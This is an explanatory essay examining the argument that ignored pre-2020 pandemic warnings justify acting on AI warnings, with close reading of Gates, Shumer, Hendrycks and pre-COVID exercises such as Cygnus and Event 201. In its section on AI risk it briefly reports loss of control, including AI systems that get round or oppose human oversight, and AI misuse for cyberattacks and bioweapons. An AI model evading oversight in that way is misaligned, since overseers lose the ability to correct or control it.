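# Ignored pandemic warnings before COVID-19 as an argument for heeding warnings about AI

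## The argument and the events behind it

In the years before COVID-19, infectious disease experts and some public figures, including Bill Gates in a 2015 talk, warned that the world was not ready for a pandemic. Since 2020, people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) have cited the failure to heed those warnings as a reason to act on warnings about AI now. This reasoning can be called the Cassandra argument. It holds that because expert warnings of one disaster were ignored and proved right, current expert warnings of another deserve action.

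The name comes from Greek myth. The god Apollo gave Cassandra, a Trojan princess, the gift of true prophecy but cursed her so that nobody would believe her. She warned the Trojans that Greek soldiers were hiding inside the wooden horse, but they insulted her, and the city fell.

Calling an expert a Cassandra before the event assumes the point in dispute, which is whether the warning is right. In the myth a god guarantees that Cassandra is right, but no one can guarantee that for a living expert. Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism official, thinks this difficulty is manageable. He and R. P. Eddy built their 2017 book, *Warnings*, around the term. In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, he argues that certain shared attributes let people tell a Cassandra in advance from a Chicken Little, who spreads baseless fear. He named some of them at a talk covered in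 MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*: a Cassandra is a recognised expert in the field, works from data, and has invited other experts to prove the data wrong.

Clarke and Eddy discussed pandemics and AI in the same book, three years before COVID-19. According to Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018), they presented the concerns of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that a single AI could take over the world, and those of experts who called precautions against plagues woefully inadequate. The reviewer, a professional investor, was not very persuaded by the pandemic chapter because he expected to hear such complaints regardless of how well the authorities were doing. The pandemic came two years later, but the reviewer's point still has some force, since a complaint that people would make in any case carries little information even when a disaster follows it.

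### COVID-19 and the fears about AI

The World Health Organization (WHO), in *World health statistics 2026* (2026), estimates that 22.1 million more people died between 2020 and 2023 than expected from past trends. This measure, excess mortality, covers deaths from all causes, so it includes people whose infections were never recorded and people who died because the pandemic disrupted ordinary health care. Reported COVID-19 deaths over the same years totaled 7.0 million. For 2021, the worst year, WHO estimates 10.4 million excess deaths, and the Global Burden of Disease Study, a separate research project, gives a similar estimate of 9.97 million in *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates in 204 countries*. The economic figure is less certain. The International Monetary Fund projected in 2022 that the pandemic would cost about $13.8 trillion in lost output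 through 2024, as Agarwal, Farrar and colleagues (2022) report in *A Global Strategy to Manage the Long-Term Risks of COVID-19*.

AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes catastrophe, covers two different fears, one of which is misuse by people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes criminal groups and state-associated attackers who already use AI in cyberattacks. It also describes how several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological and chemical weapons.

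The other fear is loss of control. Bengio and colleagues define this as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a broader definition, under which developers have lost control once they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. Loss of control can be passive, when people hand important decisions to AI systems under competitive pressure or out of trust, or active, when a system gets round or opposes human oversight.

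The evidence is stronger for the fear of misuse than for the fear of loss of control. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose writing group works mainly in Beijing, lists misuse among the risks that have already caused tangible harm. It classes loss of control among catastrophic and existential risks, and says the conditions that could trigger such risks are not well enough understood. Someone who compares AI with COVID-19 may have either fear in mind, and the comparison may hold better for one than the other.

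### The argument step by step

Set out in full, the Cassandra argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Experts warned of a pandemic before 2020.
2. Governments did not act adequately.
3. Acting would have prevented much of the harm.
4. Warnings about AI resemble those warnings in the respects that matter.
5. So warnings about AI deserve action now.

People usually shorten the argument to say that experts warned about a pandemic and nobody listened, and now experts are warning about AI. This leaves out premise 3, that acting would have prevented much of the harm. Ignoring a correct warning does no harm if none of the measures on offer would have worked. The omission is easy to miss because, with 22 million dead, it seems obvious that preparation would have saved a great many people. But the death toll and lost output measure the total damage, so they give only a rough upper limit on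 what better preparation would have saved.

Support for premise 3 would come from cases in which some people heeded a warning and others facing the same hazard did not. Bayesian Investor takes one from Clarke and Eddy's chapter on the Fukushima nuclear accident. Many people had apparently warned that Japan's standard tsunami precautions overlooked evidence of a great wave in 869. Those in charge of at least one nuclear site believed the warning and protected the site adequately, but those at Fukushima did not, and the tsunami wrecked the reactors there. The nearest equivalent for COVID-19 is a comparison between well-prepared and badly prepared countries.

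Premise 2, that governments did not act adequately, depends on what counts as adequate. Governments had done something about pandemics before 2020, and the fact that a disaster occurred is not enough to show that their actions were inadequate. Clarke's account of why officials ignore warnings helps explain neglect, but does not always show that it was foolish. He describes a "first occurrence syndrome", in which people discount whatever has not happened within their own memory, and organisations in which responsibility is so widely spread that nobody acts. He also describes decision-makers who ask a lone expert which other experts agree. That response can be fatal, but it is fairly sensible when the expert is a stranger with alarming news.

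Most of the difficulty with premise 4 comes from the phrase "in the respects that matter". Any two warnings are alike in some ways and different in others, so someone has to decide which similarities count. Clarke and Eddy's template for assessing warnings, the Cassandra Coefficient, has four headings: the person who gives the warning, the nature of the issue, the decision-makers and the critics. Bayesian Investor, a sceptical reviewer, applied it to the warnings about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, which were correct and which regulators ignored. The reviewer's scoring gave those warnings a somewhat low priority, though the reviewer suspects that Clarke and Eddy would score them differently. If careful readers can disagree that much about a case whose outcome they already know, the template alone will not settle whether AI warnings resemble pandemic warnings.

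The argument concludes only that warnings about AI deserve action. A warning can deserve action even if it is probably false, just as a smoke alarm is worth checking when there is probably no fire. People who think an AI catastrophe is unlikely can still accept the conclusion, and believing one is likely does not commit anyone to this argument for it. The conclusion also does not specify what action to take.

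### Two arguments often mixed with it

Two other comparisons between AI and COVID-19 circulate, and both are easy to take for the Cassandra argument.

In the February 2020 comparison, AI is at the stage COVID-19 had reached that month, when a few people saw what was coming and most did not. The best-known version is *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), by Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company. He recalls how the world changed within about three weeks and places AI in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than COVID-19. This is a claim about timing, and it concerns a different kind of harm, since Shumer writes mostly about work. He cites a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He advises individuals to pay for the best models, practise with them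 for an hour a day and build up savings. Governments that ignored experts are not central to his argument, and he recommends adapting early without suggesting that anyone could have prevented the change.

The virus was already spreading by February 2020. The warnings in the Cassandra argument date from years earlier, when there was no outbreak to point to and the case for action rested on the general likelihood of one. Either argument can therefore fail without the other. If offices in 2031 look much as they do now, Shumer will have been wrong about the phase, but a warning that governments are unprepared for AI-assisted weapons could still be sound. A reader could also accept all of Shumer's claims about jobs and still think the fear of catastrophe is misplaced.

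The other argument is that governments handled a familiar kind of danger poorly in 2020, so they will probably handle an unfamiliar one like AI no better, even if they get some warning. They had earlier epidemics such as SARS to learn from, and early that year they had plain signs of a new one. Many still let weeks pass in which they could have bought protective equipment and expanded testing.

This argument and the Cassandra argument both start from official failure, but this one is a prediction about how governments will behave, while the Cassandra argument is about how they should behave. There is little point in appealing to governments unless they can do better than they did before 2020. A person can hold both views, and think that warnings about AI deserve action and will probably not get it. But the more weight that person puts on institutional failure, the less sense it makes to appeal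 to governments as they are, and the stronger the case for mending the institutions first or for looking to people who can act without them.

### Forecasts, warnings and recommendations

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating forecasts, warnings and recommendations as the same thing. A forecast is a claim that something will happen, preferably with a date or a probability. A warning is a claim that something may happen and that people are not ready for it. A recommendation is a proposed action.

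Clarke's examples show that a claim about a present weakness can be checked right away, whereas checking a forecast mostly means waiting. Ivor van Heerden, a researcher at Louisiana State University, modelled hurricane storm surges and concluded that the levees of New Orleans could not withstand a storm as strong as Hurricane Katrina, which struck in 2005. The part of his warning about the levees could be checked from the start, because they were already too weak, whether or not a hurricane ever came. A claim that a country has too few masks or laboratories can be checked in the same way, and a decade without a pandemic does not refute it.

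Recommendations also raise the question of whether the measure would work at an acceptable cost. Clarke recommends a National Warning Office in the Executive Office of the President, with a broad mandate to look for dangers that no other part of the American government is addressing. One could accept every warning in his book and still doubt that such an office would achieve much. Bayesian Investor, who is also unconvinced by several of the warnings, thinks the office is cheap enough to try but sees little reason to expect much from it. The reviewer writes of the climate chapter that "expertise at identifying problems doesn't imply expertise at solving them."

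Statements about AI differ in the same way. Bengio and colleagues give a warning but make no specific policy recommendations. They describe a dilemma in which acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. The World Internet Conference recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set thresholds in advance and keep the means to shut a system down. The one-sentence statement on extinction risk in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) falls between the two, since its signatories ask for the risk to be given priority but name no measures.

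Unlike Cassandra, who knew that Troy would fall, Gates gave a warning in 2015 rather than a forecast. People who later credited him with having predicted COVID-19 treated the warning as a forecast, and the difference matters when they apply the lesson to AI. If the pandemic experts had known what was coming, it would be tempting to infer that the AI experts know too. If they had instead seen a serious possibility and a lack of readiness, their example gives at most a reason to find out how ready anyone is for AI. Choosing what to do about the answer takes a further argument about which measures would work.

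## How the comparison has been used about AI

People who compare AI with COVID-19 seldom state all four premises of the Cassandra argument, and some are making a different argument. Their exact wording matters because a remark about what the public overlooked supports the Cassandra argument less than a remark about what experts told governments.

### Off the public's radar

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published its statement on extinction risk from AI on 30 May 2023. In the press release, its director, Dan Hendrycks, said that pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19". He added that it was not too early to set up institutions so that AI risks "don't catch us off guard".

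Hendrycks was talking about the public. He did not say that experts had warned of a pandemic, or that governments had heard them and done too little, so his remark lacks premises 1 and 2. His remaining point, that a danger can be serious while most people give it no thought, is true, and it answers anyone who thinks AI must be safe because others aren't worried about it. But it gives no reason to think AI is dangerous, since most of the things people never think about are harmless. A listener who knows that specialists had worried about pandemics for years can supply the missing premises and hear the remark as the full Cassandra argument.

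A poll cited elsewhere in the Center's release also casts doubt on Hendrycks's comparison. In it, 61% of Americans said they believed AI threatens humanity's future, which suggests that AI was already on the public's radar in 2023, whereas Hendrycks says pandemics were not in 2019. He could reply that people call many things a threat when a pollster asks, then pay no attention to them for months.

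The statement itself mentions pandemics to convey how serious the risk from AI is, not to argue from ignored warnings. Its signatories asked the world to treat extinction risk from AI as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Someone who thought governments had handled COVID-19 well could still have signed. The signatories included professors who study pandemics, so at least some experts on pandemics find the comparison reasonable, though that expertise does not make them authorities on AI.

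Hendrycks used nuclear weapons as his example of success, saying that the world had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that AI needs the same level of effort. The pandemic remark may show the harm that neglect causes, but it could not show that prevention can work, because the pandemic caught people off guard.

### From the 2015 talk to bioterrorism

Bill Gates has made the Cassandra argument more completely than Hendrycks did. In his annual letter of January 2026, reprinted in Fortune as *Read Bill Gates's 2026 annual letter in full* (Pringle, 2026), he names two big challenges from AI over the next decade: its use by bad actors and its effect on jobs. On bad actors, he recalls warning in a 2015 talk that the world was not ready for a pandemic, and writes that proper preparation would have made the suffering from COVID-19 "dramatically less". In the next sentence he says that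 a non-government group using open source AI tools, which anyone can download and modify, to design a biological weapon is now an even greater risk than a natural pandemic.

People usually leave out the middle step, premise 3. Gates gives no evidence for it in the letter, but he does at least claim that preparation would have worked.

He can also defend premise 4 more easily than most people who use the argument, because the AI danger he has chosen is itself a pandemic, so he hardly needs an analogy. An engineered pathogen would spread from person to person much as a natural one does, and tests, vaccines and protective equipment would help against both.

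That advantage comes with a much narrower conclusion. The passage has no bearing on loss of control, and a government that accepted it might reasonably spend the money on vaccine research and leave AI alone. To reach a conclusion about AI, Gates must also claim that AI tools make such an attack appreciably more likely. He asserts this in the letter without giving a probability or a worked example. The companies that added safeguards in 2025 did so because they could not rule out that their models would help novices build such weapons, which gives the claim some support. The word "greater" is also ambiguous. An engineered pandemic could be a greater risk than a natural one because it is more likely or because it would kill more people, and these call for different evidence.

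The comparison became broader as other people repeated it. GeekWire, a technology news site, reported that Gates was likening the situation to his warnings before COVID-19 and urging the world to act before AI's disruptions become unmanageable. In the letter, Gates brings up the pandemic only in connection with bioterrorism, then discusses jobs as a separate challenge whose effects he calls hard to model. Readers of the news report could easily conclude that he had offered COVID-19 as a precedent for AI in general, including unemployment, for which it is a much weaker precedent.

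Gates ends the letter hopefully. One of his two reasons for optimism is the human ability to anticipate problems and prepare for them, although a few paragraphs earlier he describes a pandemic for which nobody had prepared properly. He thinks leaders can do better than they did before 2020. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, had drawn gloomier lessons from the pandemic in a 2020 essay on how institutions might respond to AI.

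### Gates's later warnings

On 26 August 2026 Gates published *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, an essay of nearly 6,000 words that says dealing with AI's effects should be the world's top priority. He mentions neither the 2015 talk nor COVID-19 in the long extracts that the Italian newspaper Il Foglio printed as *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates*, or in the abridged English text, *Guest essay*. The published accounts of his interviews that month with The New York Times, Axios and GeekWire don't mention the talk either. Pandemics do come up, as something AI might cause.

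Gates draws the essay's precedents from elsewhere. He recalls that American unemployment reached about 25% in 1933 and eventually fell as growth returned, but argues that jobs lost to AI will not come back with the economic cycle. He cites nuclear inspections, aviation rules and the agreements that protect the ozone layer as models for a new international body. He also cites the reorganisation of the American government after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Alexander (2026), in *Notes on Bill Gates' AI manifesto*, reads him as raising that comparison only to set it aside as too small. The reorganisation followed a disaster, whereas Gates wants governments to build the new institutions before disruption forces them into crisis mode. His example therefore shows that a very large reform is possible, but not that anyone will undertake one in time.

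There is some tension between the essay and the January letter. Gates now writes that analogies with past innovations are misleading, because no earlier technology spread so quickly or could think like a human. He repeats the point in *My open letter to Congress about AI*, published in early December 2026, calling the comparison with personal computers and the internet "totally misleading". Strictly, he can hold both views, because the analogies he rejects are about what a technology does to society, while the one he drew in January was about whether anyone is ready. But premise 4 is a claim of likeness, and any precedent gives a writer's argument less support the more he insists that AI is like nothing before it.

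In the August interviews he relied on different neglected warnings, from the AI industry itself. He told GeekWire that people in AI had for years described points at which the industry would stop and think hard, including when the technology made it easier to build a bioweapon or launch a cyberattack, and when people lost control of it. "We're in the process of crossing every single one of those thresholds," he said.

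This argument does not need a comparison with pandemics, because the warnings were about AI from the start. The people who gave them also had no obvious reason to invent them. Its weakness is vagueness. There is no clear point at which AI starts "making it easier to build a bioweapon", so a company could say in good faith that its models have not reached it. Gates has made the same complaint about the American government's voluntary testing programme, under which companies submit their most powerful models before release. He asked what threshold the testers are looking for and what happens when a model crosses it.

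He proposes that governments require monitoring of any model that can design new molecules, whether free or commercial, and write the rule so that nobody can copy the model elsewhere and remove the monitoring. This recommendation addresses the same danger as the January passage but is much more definite than anything in it.

His claims about the future also became stronger over the year. In January he wrote of risks that the world needed to manage better. In August he told Axios that on the current course there was "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" (Fried 2026, *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*). This is a loose forecast, and the fact that Gates was right to give a warning in 2015 does not show that he forecasts well.

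The December letter to Congress also uses COVID-19 as an example, but with nearly the opposite meaning. Marsano (2026), in *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan*, reports that Gates wants federal money to track job losses and retrain workers because, he says, only the federal government can act on the necessary scale. His examples are public employment during the Great Depression, the education of veterans after the Second World War and the trillions of dollars that the federal government mobilised during COVID-19. The pandemic, which in January was an example of governments failing to prepare, is now an example of a government responding on a grand scale once the emergency had come. Both can be true, but the December example is awkward for Gates because he also tells Congress that waiting until the effect on jobs is much larger will be too late. A sceptic could answer that the government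 found the money in 2020 without much preparation and could do so again.

### Gates's record as a reason to listen

Readers could also take the January letter as an argument that because Gates was right about pandemics, people should listen to him about AI. He does not say this, but recalling his own correct warning just before giving a new one will bring it to mind. This argument is separate from the Cassandra argument, which depends on what experts in general said and what governments did about it, and which would lose only a famous example if Gates had never given the talk.

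Infectious disease experts were giving the same warning in 2015. His success therefore suggests that he can tell which specialists to believe and can explain their concerns to a large audience, but it does not show that he is unusually good at predicting events.

The same skill could help Gates with AI. He knows software far better than viruses, and he told The New York Times that coding is the subject he knows best. In the version of that interview that The Philadelphia Inquirer printed as *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), he says he was shocked to find that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, is in a meaningful sense better at coding than he is. He defers to specialists on loss of control, and cites Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research. He also relies on private conversations with technology executives, nearly all of whom he says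 are worried. Readers cannot check those conversations, so his record matters when they decide whether to believe him.

A fair record of Bill Gates's predictions would include his misses. Tom's Guide's *Bill Gates says only four jobs are safe from AI* credits him with foreseeing digital assistants and remote work years before they were common, then lists seven predictions that did not age well. Anyone who makes public predictions for decades will get some right and some wrong. COVID-19 made his pandemic warning famous, and people who cite only that one are choosing it because it came true.

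Gates's record on AI is more relevant than his record on pandemics, and it is mixed. *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons* (Pringle, 2023) reported that he dismissed fears that AI could destroy humanity and said it was "not as grim as some people think". By September 2026 he was calling AI "the most dangerous thing humans have ever gone near" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *'A billion deaths': Bill Gates warns about AI in the wrong hands*). Gates says that recent progress far surpassed his expectations, and that he used to think losing control of AI was a problem for many years from now. It is to his credit that he changed his mind in response to evidence, but by his own account he underestimated AI until quite recently, so his current alarm rests much more on new evidence than on foresight. He has been more consistent about jobs. He first proposed a tax on robots nine years ago, when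 many people dismissed the idea, and he still supports one.

Gates told The New York Times that he might be a flawed messenger because of his wealth and his history as Microsoft's aggressive chief executive. In 2000 a federal court found that the company had repeatedly abused its monopoly while he ran it. CTV News reported that he also acknowledged he still has deep financial ties to the technology industry. He says the profits from his investments will go to the Gates Foundation, which intends to spend its remaining US$200 billion within twenty years.

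Those ties make his warning somewhat more believable, because he and his foundation stand to lose money if new taxes and mandatory reviews lower the value of technology companies. The ties may also affect what he leaves out. In the interview he accused the industry of knowingly playing down the dangers, but he avoided criticising Microsoft or any other company by name.

In August, Gates gave reasons for being heard that were unrelated to pandemics. He described himself as a technologist and industry insider who no longer has to run a company for profit and who has spent decades working on inequality. These claims to knowledge and independence bear more directly on AI than one correct warning about disease does. Alexander adds that Gates is worth reading because his wealth and contacts make him extraordinarily influential. That is a reason to know what Gates thinks even for someone who doubts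 he is right.

Gates's reputation has also suffered from his past dealings with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which a House committee questioned him about in June 2026. GeekWire notes that nobody has accused Gates of wrongdoing. The matter may well affect how many people listen to him, but not whether a model can help someone design a pathogen. Similarly, his good record can justify listening to him, but his particular claims still need their own evidence.

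### The "this seems overblown" phase

Shumer's essay of February 2026, which Fortune republished in shortened form, opens in February 2020, a different moment from the one Gates recalls. At that time, someone stockpiling toilet paper seemed to have spent too long on strange parts of the internet. Shumer says he had been giving friends and family a polite version of what was happening in AI because the honest version made him sound as if he had lost his mind.

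His main evidence is his own job, where he writes that he is no longer needed for the technical work. He says he describes an app in plain English and leaves the computer for four hours, while the AI writes tens of thousands of lines of code, opens the app, clicks through it as a user would and fixes the problems it finds. When he tests the result, he says, it is usually perfect. He also cites a managing partner at a large law firm who uses AI for hours every day and expects it to do most of his work before long. He tells people who tried ChatGPT in 2023 and were unimpressed that they were right at the time, but that the free versions most people use are more than a year behind the paid ones.

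Shumer insists that "we're not making predictions", only reporting what has already happened to people in technology, but his warning that everyone else is next is a prediction. Still, it gives the comparison its most sensible reading. On that reading, programmers are in the position of the first infected city in early 2020, and what happened to them will happen to lawyers, accountants and doctors, because AI is a general substitute for cognitive work and improves at everything at once.

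The most obvious objection to the comparison itself concerns speed. Shumer says COVID-19 changed the world in about three weeks, but the job forecasts he cites run from one to five years. Gates, who is not optimistic about employment, wrote in August that AI had hit white-collar jobs "modestly", with the losses falling on younger workers, and in December he still called the effect relatively small. Ten months after February 2020, the pandemic had closed schools and offices across most of the world. The comparison has therefore already failed as a timetable, though the job forecasts themselves have not failed, because they are not yet due.

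Another difficulty is that real disasters and false alarms both seem overblown to most people early on, so people can recognise the "this seems overblown" phase of a real disaster only in hindsight. Although Shumer's account of his working week is evidence about AI, the public's lack of interest in it is not evidence that he is right.

The comparison is also shaky on how AI use spreads. A virus infects people whether or not they want it, but firms choose whether to use AI, and Shumer himself expects regulation and legal liability to slow some industries down. Gates describes a process more like contagion. In the August essay, he argues that once one company replaces workers and cuts its prices, its competitors come under enormous pressure to do the same. If he is right, adoption could speed up sharply after a slow start. It would still depend on investment and hiring decisions, which governments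 can influence with taxes and rules, as Gates wants them to.

Other objections apply only to the forecasts about work. Programming may be unusual because a program can be run and tested at once, as the AI in Shumer's example does, while a legal argument or a diagnosis can't be checked as quickly. Cheaper code may also increase the demand for code. Gates makes this point in both January and August, and for that reason expects smaller net losses in software engineering. Shumer also has a stake in the matter, as an investor in AI and the head of an AI company who advises his readers to take out paid subscriptions. These are reasons to doubt his estimate of how many office jobs will disappear and how soon. Someone who accepted all of them could still believe that AI is about to cause a different sudden shock, such as a wave of cyberattacks, and that most people are not paying attention.

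Even if Shumer is right about the timing, his advice would not apply to governments. He presents being early as a way to get ahead at work, and says the advantage disappears once everyone has caught on. By contrast, each person who takes precautions against a virus also lowers the risk for everyone else.

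## What was warned before 2020 and how far it was ignored

The first two premises of the Cassandra argument are that experts warned of a pandemic and that governments did not act adequately. Most of the documents that bear on these premises are now public, though people who use the argument rarely quote them. The experts had different diseases in mind and wanted different measures, and several of them described something rather unlike COVID-19.

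### From new diseases in general to bat coronaviruses

Laurie Garrett, an American science journalist, gave one of the best-known early warnings in her 1994 book *The Coming Plague*. She describes outbreaks of Ebola, Lassa fever, AIDS and other diseases, and argues that crowded cities, air travel, damaged ecosystems and careless use of antibiotics were giving microbes new opportunities. She wanted better surveillance for new diseases and stronger public health services. She did not say when a pandemic would come or which virus was most likely to cause it.

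In 1994 nobody had much reason to suspect a coronavirus, because until late 2002 doctors knew the coronaviruses that infect people mainly as a cause of colds, according to *Module 1*, the first report of the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic (Hallett, 2024). Garrett's warning was so broad that almost any large outbreak would have fulfilled it. Her account of the causes is more impressive, since expert witnesses told the inquiry nearly thirty years later that urbanisation and globalisation had made it easier for new pathogens to spread.

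More specific warnings followed the outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a disease caused by a new coronavirus. The outbreak began in China in November 2002 and reached 33 countries, infecting more than 8,000 people and killing more than 700 before health authorities brought it under control in July 2003. *Review of Bats and SARS* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2006) described the discovery of similar viruses in horseshoe bats and raised the possibility of future outbreaks from other bat coronaviruses.

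In October 2007, Vincent Cheng, Susanna Lau, Patrick Woo and Kwok-Yung Yuen of the University of Hong Kong published a long review of SARS research. They noted that coronaviruses readily exchange genetic material, which can produce new strains, and called the reservoir of SARS-like viruses in horseshoe bats, together with the custom of eating exotic mammals in southern China, "a time bomb". They urged preparation in case SARS returned or other new viruses emerged from animals or laboratories.

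Few warnings were more accurate about the biology than the four microbiologists' review. They named the right family of viruses and were not far wrong about the place, since COVID-19 first appeared in Wuhan, in central China. But they did not say how likely such an outbreak was or how large it might be. SARS had ended within eight months, so a health minister who read the review could reasonably have expected another outbreak of about that size. Most of the review covers the biology, diagnosis and treatment of the disease, and it offers little that a government could have used as a plan.

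### What Gates said in 2015

Bill Gates spoke at the TED conference in Vancouver in March 2015, when Ebola had killed more than 10,000 people in West Africa. He began with the barrel of food and water that his family kept in the basement in case of nuclear war, then said that if anything killed over 10 million people in the next few decades, it would most likely be a highly infectious virus rather than a war (*Bill Gates TED Talk Transcript from 2015*). He ranked the two dangers without claiming that either would happen. He also complained that governments had put huge sums into nuclear deterrents but "very little in a system to stop an epidemic" (quoted in World Economic Forum, 2020).

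Gates said Ebola had not spread further because health workers had acted heroically, the virus does not travel through the air, and, by luck, it had mostly stayed out of big cities. People with Ebola are also usually too ill to move about by the time they can infect others. The next virus, he said, might leave people feeling well enough to board a plane or go to a market while they were infectious. He used a model of an airborne disease like the 1918 flu spreading around the world to show the audience what such a virus could do. *The Ebola Crisis Was Terrible. But Next Time Could Be Much Worse* (Gates, 2015), a newspaper column published on the day of the talk, draws the same contrast between Ebola and diseases such as flu.

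Gates asked for stronger health systems in poor countries, a reserve of trained medical workers ready to deploy at short notice, and military help to transport and supply them. He also wanted regular simulations, which he called "germ games", and more research on vaccines and diagnostic tests. He had no exact budget, but said the cost would be modest compared with the $3 trillion that the World Bank expected a worldwide flu epidemic to cost.

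Much of this list came from the Ebola epidemic, when help was slow to reach West Africa. A medical reserve for poor countries would have done little for the hospitals in New York and Milan that ran short of equipment and beds in 2020, though vaccine research and simulations would have helped anywhere.

### *A World at Risk*

The most detailed public warning came in September 2019, when the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a group of 15 politicians, agency heads and experts convened by the World Bank and WHO, published *A World at Risk*. The Board wrote that the world was not prepared for a fast-moving pandemic of a deadly respiratory pathogen. It based its scenario on the 1918 flu, allowing for a population four times as large and travel to anywhere in the world in under 36 hours.

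The Board asked for seven actions and set measures of progress for each, all due by September 2020. It wanted heads of government to appoint a senior official to coordinate preparations across departments and to hold regular exercises. It also wanted donors to fund a universal flu vaccine and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, and countries to agree on sharing the genetic sequence of any new pathogen immediately. The United Nations was to run at least two exercises, including one on the deliberate release of a lethal respiratory pathogen. The Board estimated that acceptable preparedness would cost one to two dollars per person a year in most countries.

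One of its long-term goals was for manufacturers to start making vaccines, including nucleic acid vaccines, within days of obtaining a new sequence. In January 2020, Moderna and BioNTech began designing nucleic acid vaccines within about two weeks of Chinese scientists publishing the new virus's sequence.

The first known cases of COVID-19 came about three months after the Board published its report. No government could have completed the seven actions in that time, so the failure to complete them by early 2020 does not show that anyone had ignored the Board. Its review of earlier recommendations, which expert panels had made after the 2009 flu pandemic and the Ebola epidemic, is better evidence of neglect. The Board found that governments and agencies had carried out many of them poorly or not at all. The G7 countries, for instance, had promised at four separate meetings to help 76 countries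 build the capacities that international health rules require, but had not monitored whether they kept the promise.

Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of WHO, said in his speech presenting the findings that the message was not new and that "we have not been listening" (WHO, *Global Preparedness Board Annual Report Launch*, 2019). He also said that pandemic flu kept him awake at night.

### The exercises

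Some of the most specific warnings came from inside governments. In October 2016 more than 950 people from the UK's governments, health services, local emergency partnerships and prisons took part in Exercise Cygnus. For three days they worked through the seventh week of an imaginary flu pandemic that affected up to half the population, with a vaccine on order but not yet available. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020), completed in 2017, concluded that the country's plans, policies and capability were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

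The Exercise Cygnus report supported its conclusions with 22 detailed lessons. Some plans referred to organisations that no longer existed, and some officials relied on their memories of the 2009 flu pandemic because they had no written plan. Local responders doubted that the social care system could take the patients hospitals would discharge to free beds. In spring 2020, English hospitals discharged thousands of patients into care homes for that purpose. But Cygnus began in week seven of a simulated pandemic, so participants could not practise stopping a virus early.

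Eight months before Cygnus, officials rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak. Public Health England's *Exercise Alice* (2016) describes a one-day discussion of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), held at the chief medical officer's request. In the scenario, travellers returning from Saudi Arabia bring the disease to London and Birmingham, and the outbreak grows to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. The participants argued most about whether to restrict the movements of exposed people, including those without symptoms, and whether to do so by request or by law. They agreed on 12 actions, including a plan comparing quarantine with self-isolation and a briefing paper on South Korea's 2015 MERS outbreak. These issues were much closer to those of 2020 than anything in Cygnus, although the imagined outbreak was far smaller than the real one.

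The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, ran from January to August 2019. It ended with a four-day exercise in mid-August that brought together federal, state and local officials and private companies (City of Chicago, 2019). The scenario involved a strain of flu called H7N9, with the first American case in Chicago. According to *Crimson Contagion*, an online summary, participants took up the scenario 47 days after that case. The exercise showed that the federal government lacked the money to respond to a severe flu pandemic and that participants were unsure which federal agency did what. The organisers drafted these findings in October 2019, which again left almost no time to act on them.

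That same month the World Economic Forum, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Gates Foundation held Event 201, a public simulation in New York. Their imaginary disease was a new coronavirus that passed from pigs to people. Specialists could therefore picture a coronavirus pandemic before 2020, even if most of them expected flu.

### The warnings compared with what came

The scenarios are easiest to compare with the outcome by number of deaths. The worldwide figure for COVID-19 is WHO's estimate of excess deaths, and the British and American figures are official counts.

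| Warning or exercise | Imagined disease | Imagined deaths | Deaths in the COVID-19 pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates's talk, 2015 | Airborne virus like the 1918 flu | Over 30 million worldwide | 22.1 million worldwide, 2020 to 2023 |
| Exercise Cygnus, 2016 | Flu | 200,000 to 400,000 in the UK | Over 225,000 in the UK by June 2023 |
| Crimson Contagion, 2019 | H7N9 flu | 586,000 in the US | Over 1.1 million in the US by 2023 |
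| *A World at Risk*, 2019 | Respiratory pathogen like the 1918 flu | 50 to 80 million worldwide | 22.1 million worldwide, 2020 to 2023 |
| Event 201, 2019 | New coronavirus | 65 million worldwide in 18 months | 22.1 million worldwide, 2020 to 2023 |

All of these are within a factor of four of what happened. That is only modest evidence of good forecasting, because planners choose scenarios to put a system under strain, not because they think them the most likely outcomes. But the comparison does show that people who warned of millions of deaths were not exaggerating what could happen.

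The economic estimates were less accurate. The Board, using World Bank figures, estimated that a flu pandemic as severe as that of 1918 would cost $3 trillion, whereas the International Monetary Fund projected that COVID-19 would cost $13.8 trillion through 2024. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the second covers several years of lost output. Still, the planners seem to have expected a deadlier virus to do less economic damage than COVID-19 did, probably in part because few of them imagined governments closing much of the economy for months.

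Prolonged lockdowns are the largest gap in the warnings. The Board mentioned school and business closures in a footnote and said little about what they would involve. Hallett called the British stay-at-home order of 23 March 2020 "hitherto unimaginable" and found that no exercise in any part of the UK had tested lockdowns, compulsory distancing, mass testing or mass contact tracing. Ministers came near the subject only once, in February 2017, after Cygnus, when they agreed to consider encouraging people in non-essential jobs to stay at home, as well as "more radical measures" to control transmission. Officials then left both out of the work plan.

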